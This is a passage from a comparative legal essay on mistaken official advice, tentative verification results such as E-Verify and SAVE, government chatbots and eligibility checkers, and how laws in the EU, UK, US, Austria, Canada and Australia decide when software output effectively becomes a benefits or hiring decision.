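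A clear promise can bind a public body. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had told a small group of severely disabled patients that a particular house would be their "home for life". The Court of Appeal held that closing it would be an unjustified breach of that promise. But a promise cannot give a public body powers that it lacks. If an English office wrongly told a household that it qualified for a benefit, a court could not normally order the office to pay when the statute forbade payment.

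Pintarich might have struggled in England as well. The ATO did have the power to cancel his interest, so his letter would have passed that test. But even the majority, which read the letter his way, thought it was open to more than one interpretation. Australian courts do not enforce expectations about an outcome as English courts do. Pintarich also tried on appeal to rely on contract and estoppel (a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on), but the judges held that he had raised them too late.

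### The United States: wrong advice and public money

American courts have been much less willing to make the government honour a mistaken answer. In June 1974 Ann Hansen asked Don Connelly, who worked for the Social Security Administration (SSA), whether she qualified for a benefit for mothers. He told her she did not, although she did. According to an SSA ruling, the agency's internal manual instructed staff to recommend a written application to anyone who was uncertain, but Connelly did not do so, and Hansen left without applying.

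Hansen learned about a year later that she was eligible, applied, and received benefits with 12 months of back payments, the most the statute allowed. She argued that she was also owed payments for the 12 months before her conversation with Connelly. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected her claim in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). It held that a valid regulation required written applications, that courts could not overlook the regulation because an employee had made a mistake, and that the manual had no legal force. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan.

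Charles Richmond's case was harder because he had asked the right question and got a written answer. Richmond was a former Navy welder with a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. He wanted extra work as a school bus driver, so he asked Navy personnel staff about the limit. They told him the old rule, which Congress had since tightened, and gave him an out-of-date form that repeated it. He took the work and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993.

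In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court majority relied on the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. If officials' mistakes could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had not approved. The Court held that estoppel cannot support a claim for a payment that a statute does not permit, but it left open whether estoppel could apply against the government in other kinds of cases.

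Written advice still has some advantages in American law. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government recover overpayments from a health care provider that had followed wrong advice from an insurer that administered claims for the government. The Court considered it unreasonable to rely on the advice, partly because it was oral. It reasoned that someone who has to write advice down is more likely to think about it, and that others can then check it.

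The justices' approach leaves it to Congress to repair the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a brief on estoppel that Congress had reserved for itself the choice of when to waive the law. Congress acted on Hansen's problem in 1989, and Social Security law now treats a person as having applied on the date when an agency officer or employee gave them wrong information that kept them from applying. The statute does not mention software, so someone misled by a chatbot would have to persuade the agency or a court that the chatbot's answer counted as an employee's.

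German social courts solved the same problem without legislation. If a benefits office breaches its duty to advise someone, and the person misses a deadline or files late as a result, the office must treat them as though it had advised them correctly. The remedy is available only where the office can lawfully correct the result. It would have fit the case of Hansen, who met every condition except the written application. It would probably not have helped Richmond, because no office can lawfully treat him as though he had not earned the money.

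### Results that postpone their own effect

Some agencies use cautious wording because they know a first answer may be wrong. US employers use a system called E-Verify to check whether a new worker may legally work in the country. Federal agencies and many of their contractors must use it. The employer enters details from the worker's identity documents, and the system compares them with Social Security and immigration records. If the details do not match, it returns a "tentative nonconfirmation", also called a mismatch.

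The employer must privately tell the worker about the mismatch and give them a notice that explains it. The worker can then contest it and, if they do, has eight federal working days to contact the relevant agency. Until the case is resolved, the employer may not dismiss or suspend the worker, cut their pay or delay their training because of the mismatch. If the agency cannot confirm the worker's status, the result becomes a "final nonconfirmation", and the employer may dismiss the worker.

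A statute forbids employers to act on a tentative result, but a worker who does nothing loses this protection, and the result becomes final. The result therefore has a legal effect from the start, even though it settles nothing, because it gives the worker a limited time to respond. The word "tentative" would do little to protect the worker without the statute, and the statute works only if employers obey it. A government-commissioned evaluation by the research firm Westat in 2007 found that some employers restricted work or delayed training while a check was pending.

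SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) does a similar job for benefits and licences. A state agency submits an applicant's details to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which checks them against immigration records. The reply may be a status, such as lawful permanent resident, or a request to "institute additional verification". In the second case, USCIS staff search further and may ask for copies of documents.

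In both replies, USCIS only reports what its records show, and the agency decides whether that status qualifies the person for the benefit. An agency should not refuse someone just because the first search found nothing. For Medicaid and SNAP, federal law also gives applicants a reasonable opportunity to provide evidence of their status. The state may not delay, refuse, reduce or end their benefits on immigration grounds before they have had that opportunity, or while USCIS is still checking documents they have supplied.

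In 2025 USCIS made SAVE free for state and local governments, let them upload many records at once and search by Social Security number, and extended the search to citizens born in the United States. States started to run their voter rolls through it, which shows what can happen when a tentative result is used in a less cautious procedure. In October 2025 Texas announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 registered voters as "potential noncitizens". Counties then wrote to voters asking for proof of citizenship, and those who did not reply within 30 days could lose their registration. Officials in Travis County found that about a quarter of the people on their list had already provided proof when they registered.

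The word "potential" was accurate, but a citizen who missed the letter could lose their registration just as surely as if the result had been "noncitizen".

### Online checkers and chatbots

An eligibility checker asks a few questions and tells the user whether they seem to qualify. It is usually not connected to a case file, and using one does not count as applying. The main study of such tools is *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky. It examines an online question-and-answer tool at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and chatbots that answered questions about immigration and student aid.

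They found that the tools tended to present complicated or unsettled law as simple, which they call "simplexity". A simplified answer can favour the user or harm them. The IRS tool sometimes told people that they could not claim a deduction when the law was more generous, and sometimes that they could when the law was stricter.

Printed leaflets also simplify the law, but Blank and Osofsky think automated answers influence people more. Users enter details of their own situation and immediately get an answer that addresses them as "you" and often leaves out qualifications, so they have good reason to think the tool has applied the law to their case. Wrong answers also do more harm to people who depend on the free tool. They may give up a claim after a discouraging answer, whereas a taxpayer with an accountant can find out that the answer is wrong.

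The professors later interviewed federal officials for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a government body that studies agency procedure. In 2022 the Conference recommended that agencies explain the limits of these tools to users, consider when good-faith reliance on an answer should protect someone from a penalty, and announce what they decide.

Newer chatbots that use language models add a different risk because they give answers that nobody at the agency wrote in advance. In 2024 the news site The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had launched for businesses. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, which was wrong under city law. A language model may give a wrong answer to one person and a correct one to the next, whereas an older tool gives the same wrong answer to everyone who clicks the same buttons, so staff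 can find and correct it. Without a record of the conversation, a person may be unable to prove what answer the chatbot gave them.

### Four ways to phrase a result

Four common phrases sound fairly similar but make quite different claims.

| Wording | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "You are eligible" | The person meets every legal condition | Whether anyone with the power to decide has approved the case |
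| "You may be eligible" | Nothing checked so far rules the person out | Almost everything |
| "You appear to meet the income test" | On the figures given, income is within the limit | Whether the figures are right, and every other condition |
| "We could not confirm" | A check did not produce a match | Whether the person qualifies, and which record is wrong |

The words "You are eligible" carry the most legal risk for an agency. In a signed letter from a German benefits office, they could be an administrative act. In England, they could help establish a legitimate expectation if the claimant had disclosed all the facts. In the United States, they would not entitle someone to money that the statute denies them. If a chatbot displays the same words, a claimant in any of these countries would find it harder to show that an authority had made a decision or a binding promise.

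"You may be eligible" is safe for the agency but of little use to the reader, because it would be true of nearly everyone who opens the page. "You appear to meet the income test" is more useful because a reader can check it. For the invented household, though, the result depends on whether the reader entered $2,700 or $3,000, which depends on whether they counted the travel payment as income. The reader therefore has to answer the hardest question and is unlikely to know the answer.

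"We could not confirm" describes only the agency's search, not the applicant. But people can easily read it as a refusal, especially if the message doesn't tell them what to do next.

### What a disclaimer can change

A disclaimer can change how a reasonable reader understands a message. That matters in Germany, where courts read letters from the recipient's viewpoint, and in England, where a relevant qualification defeats a promise. It may matter in Australia too, given Horan's remark in *Baumgarten* about clear wording.

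Wording can also keep an answer outside a statutory protection. American law requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from its wrong written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing and supplied accurate information. The IRS tool carries a notice that its answers are not advice of that kind. A user who follows a wrong answer therefore cannot use that protection, although they may still argue reasonable cause for the mistake.

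An agency can use the same space to tell readers what they may rely on. The ATO's *Decision impact statement Alcoa of Australia Ltd and Commissioner of Taxation* opens with a notice that if the document is wrong and taxpayers who relied on it reasonably and in good faith pay too little tax, they will owe no penalty or interest on the shortfall. Readers learn more from this than from a warning that the page is for general information only.

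A disclaimer can't turn a decision into advice. If an office ends someone's benefit and adds "this is not a decision", the benefit has still ended, and courts in all the systems discussed here don't treat the label as decisive. An agency also can't use a disclaimer to take away a hearing that the law guarantees. A general warning may also fail to outweigh a specific answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about a private company, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason the passenger should have known to trust one part of the website over another.

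Disclaimers are least helpful to people who never apply. Suppose the invented household enters $3,000 in a checker and sees "You do not appear to meet the income test. This is only an estimate." The second sentence is true and may protect the agency. But if the household gives up, it has no application, no filing date and no refusal to appeal, which is roughly the position Hansen was in when she went home in 1974. SNAP regulations address this risk in offices by requiring staff to encourage people who ask about food assistance to file an application the same day. A checker could do the same by putting a link to the application form beside every result, including unfavorable ones.

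## How much influence turns a recommendation into the decision

Courts generally treat a recommendation as advice if the official may lawfully reject it, even if no official ever does. Several newer laws instead base the distinction on how much the recommendation influences the outcome. Most are data protection laws or governments' rules for their own use of AI, and their thresholds differ.

An invented office helps to compare them. It pays the invented benefit and uses AI software that reads each application and marks some "not eligible". An authorised official opens each marked file, looks at it for about a minute, and refuses or approves the application. The official accepts 98 out of 100 such recommendations.

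The minute spent on each case is better evidence that the software is deciding than the 98 acceptances are. A minute is long enough to notice that an income of $4,000 is above a limit of $2,900, but too short to work out from a pay slip and an employer's letter whether a $300 travel payment was a reimbursement. The acceptances alone don't show that the software is deciding, because a careful official who read every page would have accepted the same 98 if the software was right in those cases.

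### *SCHUFA*: a credit score that banks followed

The best-known limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects people from decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule simply by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced.

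The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), made that escape much harder. The case is usually called *SCHUFA*, after a private German company that supplies credit information. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by looking at how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether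 the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court identified three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

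Under this reasoning, the decision is made when the score is produced, not when the bank refuses. A bank employee who looks at the file may be enough to make the refusal not solely automated, but this doesn't change whether the score was solely automated, because it has already been produced.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score were only a preparatory act, the bank, not SCHUFA, would have made the decision and would have to provide this information to OQ. But banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. In *IBM*, the same Court had made the company wait for the final decision because the company could challenge the preparatory steps then. OQ could not count on a similar opportunity, since SCHUFA would still have held the reasons for her score.

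The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court was less clear about how strongly the third party must draw on the score. Elsewhere in the judgment, it describes the score as playing "a determining role". The German version, in the language of the case, uses the word *maßgeblich*, which can mean anything from "significant" to "decisive". Refusal in almost all cases is clearly enough, but the Court did not say whether refusal in, for example, two thirds of cases would be.

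Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Those protections must include at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. A benefits office would normally need an authorising law, since applicants don't have a contract with it and can't freely refuse consent if they need the money.

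The invented office resembles the banks in *SCHUFA*, because its official refuses in 98% of the cases that the software marks. But the office runs the software itself, so the same body produces the output and acts on it. The office could explain the output if it chose software that allows this, which weakens the argument about a gap in protection. The Court did not say whether its reasoning applies within a single public body, and the Austrian courts had to address that question almost immediately.

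### Austria's jobseeker scores

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, started developing a system in 2016 to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties, previous career and the regional job market. It did not use data on motivation, debts, addiction or housing. The software calculated how likely a person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period, then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

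A person's group could affect the help they received. The service planned to give the most support to the middle group. People in the lowest group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training, according to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day advisers would have had to start using it, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the adviser, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the service and that some advisers might rely on the score alone.

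The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions without any human involvement, and found that the guidelines clearly required an adviser to decide. The authority had warned that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the scores routinely. The court thought this concerned whether the service would use the system properly, which was separate from whether the system was lawful.

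Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment two weeks after *SCHUFA*. It applied the new test to the employment service and gave no weight to the fact that the same body produced the score and made the decision. The judges reasoned that the adviser's final say did not settle the matter, because the lender in *SCHUFA* had also had the final say. Training and instructions might justify concluding that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still matter most.

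The judges could not tell whether the score amounted to an automated decision, because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, how much weight those factors carried, or how advisers were supposed to use the score. They sent the case back for those findings. The answer mattered because the statute governing the employment service had no provision authorising an automated decision of this kind.

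In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the employment service, finding that the advisers' involvement was substantive. PPC Land reports that advisers had to interview jobseekers before assessing their chances, and had to depart from the score if they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it. Offices also tracked how often advisers made changes, so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the scores.

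The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own judgement. The court saw no indication that the advisers would do so despite clear instructions and controls. It did not permit an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

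The ruling gives weak support to an office that already uses such a system. Using the scores never became compulsory, so the court had no record of how advisers across the country behaved under the rules it was assessing. It relied largely on how the service intended the system to work. The finding in *SCHUFA*, by contrast, concerned what banks did. Studies of whether officials depart from software's advice suggest that instructions and training often have less effect than their designers expect.

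The employment service gained little from winning. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had forced the service to delete everything it had developed, worth about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, who heads the service, said it would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

A later Austrian case limits the use of the *SCHUFA* test. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. The lower court ordered an explanation because such scores were a decisive factor for the agency's customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that order in June. It required a finding that someone had made a specific decision about the man and relied strongly on the score, not just that someone might have.

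An applicant whom the invented office refuses can easily point to a specific decision. Proving that the official relied strongly on the software would be harder, because the office holds the records of how often recommendations are accepted and how long is spent on each file. The official would have had none of the duties that persuaded the Austrian court, such as an interview before each assessment. A court that saw the records would probably find that the recommendation was the decision.

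### The US federal test: "a principal basis"

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but the Office of Management and Budget set conditions on federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include access to employment, housing, education and critical government services.

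An agency therefore has to consider both how important the decision is and how much of its justification comes from the AI. Eligibility decisions will nearly always be important enough, so most disputes will be about the AI's share of the justification. The memorandum does not set a percentage for "a principal basis". The word "a" suggests that an output can qualify even if the official also had other substantial grounds.

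Uses presumed to be high-impact include judging applications for critical federal benefits, checking whether people still qualify, detecting benefit fraud and screening candidates for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if one of its officials explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. Human oversight alone does not take a use outside the definition.

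A high-impact use is still lawful, but the agency must meet minimum conditions. It must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment, and monitor the results. It must also train the staff who use the system, provide suitable human oversight, and give people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the chief AI officer has waived the unmet condition.

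The memorandum has some large gaps for eligibility decisions. It covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a state office that handles food assistance. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. The test therefore does not cover a simple bot that closes cases with no human involvement, but it may cover a language model that drafts recommendations for an official. The memorandum also gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

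### The 2026 memo on federal hiring

The most detailed guidance on "a principal basis" is the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (27 August 2026). It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and requires an agency to identify what in fact supplies the justification for a decision. An AI output can be a principal basis even if a human formally approves the result. It is not one if it merely informs a decision that the record independently justifies.

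An appendix applies this to common hiring tasks. Two are close to an eligibility decision, and the memo presumes that both are high-impact.

Screening résumés and other documents against minimum qualifications typically falls outside the high-impact category if the AI only finds, extracts and summarises what is in the documents, and an authorised official then makes the determination. The official must review the whole application package as well as the summary, evaluate it against the requirement, and justify the result from the underlying documents. The AI's output must identify the documents it relies on, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also check the AI's accuracy on samples, with particular attention to cases that would remove somebody from consideration. The use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the outputs without looking at the record themselves.

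The other is **recommending that an applicant does not meet the minimum qualifications**. The conditions are similar, but the memo calls for particular care because the recommendation is adverse. If the official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's, and the official has not checked them against the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

For these recommendations, the file must contain reasons that cite the specific application material and the relevant factors from the job analysis, the agency's study of what the job requires. It must also record the official's independent conclusion.

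Suppose a job requires one year of relevant experience, and the AI recommends rejecting an applicant because her résumé shows only eight months. One official writes "Applicant has eight months of experience; one year required," which only repeats the AI's reason. Another official reads the résumé and notices a part-time post that the AI did not count. He decides that the work was unrelated, and records which entry he looked at and why he excluded it. Both officials reject the applicant, but only the second gives his own justification.

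Similarly, a score is typically not a principal basis if an official can trace it to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and confirm that the plan produces that score. If nobody can trace it, the score probably is a principal basis, even if an official certifies it.

The invented office would fail this test if it were a federal agency. The official cannot review the whole package, evaluate it against the rules and write an independent conclusion in one minute. The two rejected recommendations show that the official sometimes disagrees, but they don't justify the other 98 decisions. The office could pass the test without changing the software by giving the official more time and requiring proper notes.

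The two documents are in some tension. Under M-25-21, human oversight does not exempt a use of AI, but the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) considers a use generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM explains that the exemption comes from the official's own justification, not from oversight as such. This distinction makes sense in principle, but in practice an agency that describes its human review persuasively can avoid the formal duty to test the AI and assess its effects, even though errors in the AI may be what makes the review unreliable. The memo reduces this risk by calling for accuracy checks even where a use is not high-impact.

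### Thresholds in four other laws

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, among them evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, granting or withdrawing those benefits, and filtering job applications. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

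- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- perform a task that is only preparatory to an assessment

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, economic situation or behaviour. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and must register it in an EU database.

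The supplier of the invented office's software would have difficulty arguing that a recommendation is only preparatory, because the recommendation is an answer to the same question the official has to decide. The software also evaluates a household's economic situation from personal data, so it probably counts as profiling. Profiling would make it high-risk even if the official spent an hour on each file and rejected half of the recommendations.

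The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before the duties apply, unless the design has changed significantly. Until the duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more important protection for applicants in the EU.

#### The United Kingdom

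The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations describing what does and does not count. A sensible reading is that the reviewer needs enough authority, information and time to reach a different result.

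The official in the invented office has the authority, and probably has the information somewhere in the file, but doesn't have the time. The British test also applies to each decision separately. The official may have been meaningfully involved in the two cases where they read the documents and disagreed, but not in the other 98.

A British office that lost this argument would face less serious consequences than an office in the EU, because the new British rules generally permit significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as many disability benefit decisions do.

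#### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, has the lowest threshold. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision maker, including software that only follows fixed rules. The invented office's software assists the official, so the directive would cover the office even if the official rejected most of the recommendations.

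The directive then grades systems by how much harm they could do. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. On the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. This brings back the original problem, because the invented office could point out that its official signs every refusal. The directive's other duties, such as explaining decisions to the people affected and publishing the assessment, do not depend on how careful that official is.

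#### Australia

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and many businesses must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Granting or refusing a benefit under a statute is one of the law's examples. The policy must describe the kinds of personal information involved, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds they contribute to.

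A "not eligible" recommendation is almost certainly related closely enough to the refusal for the duty to apply, however carefully the official checks it. But the duty only requires the office to tell the public in general terms that it uses such software. An applicant would not learn from the privacy policy whether the software had marked their own file, and would gain no new right to an explanation or a review.

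### The invented office under each law

Each entry below is written as if the office were located in the place it covers. For the United States and Canada, the office is assumed to be federal.

| Law | When an output counts | Does the office reach the threshold? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision maker draws strongly on it | Probably | Unlawful unless an exception applies, normally a law with safeguards |
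| US memorandum M-25-21 | It is a principal basis for the decision | Yes | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human review |
| UK 2025 Act | There is no meaningful human involvement | Probably, in the 98 cases | Information and a right to human intervention |
| EU AI Act | The system is for evaluating eligibility and no exemption applies | Yes | Duties on the supplier and the office from December 2027 |
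| Canadian directive | It assists or replaces human judgement | Yes | Impact assessment, then duties by level |
| Australian privacy duty | It is substantially and directly related to the decision | Yes | A description in the privacy policy |

The office's working practices affect whether the first three laws apply. If the office gave the official half an hour for each file and required independent reasons, it could fall below those laws' thresholds without changing the software. The other three would still apply because they depend on the software's purpose or the task it performs.

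### Are functional tests workable?

Critics of functional tests argue that nobody can apply them in advance. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), welcomed the *SCHUFA* ruling but pointed out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how banks, landlords, employers or insurers will use the score. Genicot suggested that the law could treat every credit score as a decision, and noted that American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores regardless of how anyone uses them.

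This objection is strong for a company that sells scores to many customers, but weaker for a public office that controls both the software and the review. The hypothetical office cannot know before launch that its official will accept 98 recommendations out of 100, but it knows how many files it expects the official to handle in a day. If it expects 400, it can predict that the official will spend about a minute on each, and it can check the acceptance rate after the first month.

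The Austrian case still shows how much harm uncertainty can do. The employment service abandoned a system and deleted years of work, then waited five years for a court to find that the system had not violated Article 22. The authority reasonably worried that advisers would routinely accept the score, but nobody could test this because the authority stopped the system before it became compulsory. A limited trial that recorded how often advisers departed from the score, and why, would have given the courts better evidence.

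Another complaint is about self-certification, because under M-25-21 the agency that wants to use an AI system also determines whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. The chief AI officer who receives the determination works for the same agency, and the Office of Management and Budget sees the document only if it asks. The hiring memo supplies a model form with one box for "high-impact", one for "not high-impact", and a space for a concise explanation. The same memo urges agencies to adopt AI and tells them not to treat the analysis as a barrier.

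The agency must publish a summary of each determination, and its chief AI officer can reverse one at any time. Under the model form, the agency also commits to reconsider the determination if an audit shows that the human review is not working as described, but an applicant cannot force the agency to carry out that audit. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness because the supplier judges whether its own system is exempt, although outside authorities can check that judgement and impose fines. Under the GDPR, an independent regulator and the courts can examine the facts themselves, as they did in Austria.

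The best reply to both objections is that a test based on formal labels would be much easier to evade. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, and the Austrian guidelines made the adviser responsible. Both statements were accurate, but neither showed how much the score influenced the result. If a label were enough, the invented office could avoid every duty by adding one sentence to its staff manual, and its official could keep approving refusals at one a minute.

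Functional tests are harder to evade, but offices can still find ways around them. If a regulator treated a 98% acceptance rate as proof of undue influence, managers might tell officials to reject one recommendation in ten, which would give applicants arbitrary results. If the regulator looked only at the file, the office could have a language model write the official's "independent" reasons too. Canada avoids much of this by covering everything that assists a decision, although this means regulating some tools that hardly matter. That approach works well for light duties such as keeping records and telling applicants that the office used software. An outright prohibition with the same scope would be hard to justify, because few agencies could then use any software.

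For the more demanding duties, an office can measure influence directly. It could take 50 files that the software marked "not eligible", remove the recommendation, and give them to a second official with enough time to read them. If that official approves 12 of the households, the one-minute review has been missing errors. If the second official refuses all 50, the software is probably accurate. But the first official would still have contributed very little to the refusals, so the software's output could remain a principal basis for them.

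## Why eligibility decisions are reserved to authorised officials

Laws that limit how far software may influence a decision assume that somebody else should be making it. Lawyers usually defend that assumption with an argument that has four premises:

1. The law names who may decide.
2. Whoever holds a power may not let another body exercise it without authority.
3. Where the law leaves discretion, someone must consider the individual case.
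4. Someone must answer for the result and give reasons for it.

If all four premises are true of a benefit, an agency acts unlawfully when it lets software refuse the hypothetical household, even if the household earns too much to qualify. But each premise has limits, and the one about discretion hardly applies to a plain income test.

### Named deciders and delegated power

If a statute gives the power to decide to a minister or the head of an agency, a court can set aside a decision made by somebody who lacks that power, even if the decision is sensible. In principle, the decider need not be human, since some statutes name a computer. But where the statute names an office, the agency cannot substitute a computer on its own initiative.

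The rule against unlawful delegation stops the named decision-maker from passing the power to decide to someone else. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a statutory scheme let local boards discipline dock workers. The London board left discipline to its port manager, who suspended a group of dockers. The English Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal force, because nothing in the scheme allowed the board to hand over its disciplinary power.

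Ministers hold thousands of powers, so governments could not function if courts applied this rule to them strictly. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the same court held that officials may normally act in a minister's name. The owners of a food factory complained that the minister never considered their case before an official requisitioned the building. The court answered that no minister could attend to every such case personally, and that the minister was answerable to Parliament for choosing suitable officials. It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to software, which holds no office and which nobody can question or discipline.

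In *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), the High Court of Australia dealt with officials who screened out requests to the immigration minister. Australian law let the minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the migrant if the minister thought this was in the public interest. Only the minister could use the power, and the minister had no duty to consider any request. Ministerial instructions from 2016 told departmental staff to refer requests that showed "unique or exceptional circumstances" and to close most of the others themselves. Staff closed requests from Davis, a British citizen, and from another migrant without the minister seeing them.

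The government argued that the staff were only helping the minister to manage requests, but the court ruled against it by six judges to one. It held that staff who asked whether a person's circumstances were exceptional were in substance judging the public interest, which the statute reserved to the minister. The ruling left room for the minister to exclude classes of request by objective criteria. For example, an instruction not to forward requests from people who had already left the country would not require staff to make that judgement.

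A minister who used a language model to pick out the exceptional cases would probably repeat the mistake in *Davis*, but a program that applied an objective criterion chosen by the minister might be lawful. The statute in *Davis* was unusually strict, however, and most benefit laws allow the agency to delegate to caseworkers. A benefits office would make a comparable mistake if it let a contractor or a program close files when only the caseworkers held delegated power.

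### Discretion, fixed policies and borrowed opinions

An official with discretion may not fetter it by deciding in advance never to depart from a policy. The leading English case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), allows more use of fixed rules than its reputation suggests. The Board could give grants towards new industrial equipment. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the Board refused a grant because its policy excluded items costing less than £25.

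The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided the authority remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Viscount Dilhorne doubted even the need to listen, because he saw little point in making the Board consider applications that it was bound to reject under its policy.

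A computer could apply the £25 limit, but *British Oxygen* also requires a person with the power to make an exception and a way for the applicant to reach that person. An online form that rejects items under £25 and has no space for further argument would fail that requirement, even if nearly everyone who used the space would still have been refused.

Acting under dictation is a related fault, in which the official with the power lets someone else's view settle the matter. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to allow such projects only if the agriculture minister did not object. Nobody had given him an order, but the court quashed the refusal because his policy had in effect given the decision to the agriculture minister.

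A manager who tells caseworkers never to depart from the software's recommendation creates much the same arrangement. Australia's 1977 judicial review Act covers both faults, but defines dictation as acting at the direction or behest of "another person". Software is not a person, so a claimant would do better to rely on the manager's instruction or argue that the official followed a rule without regard to the merits of the case. The high acceptance rate in the hypothetical office would be useful evidence for the claimant, but would not prove that the official felt bound.

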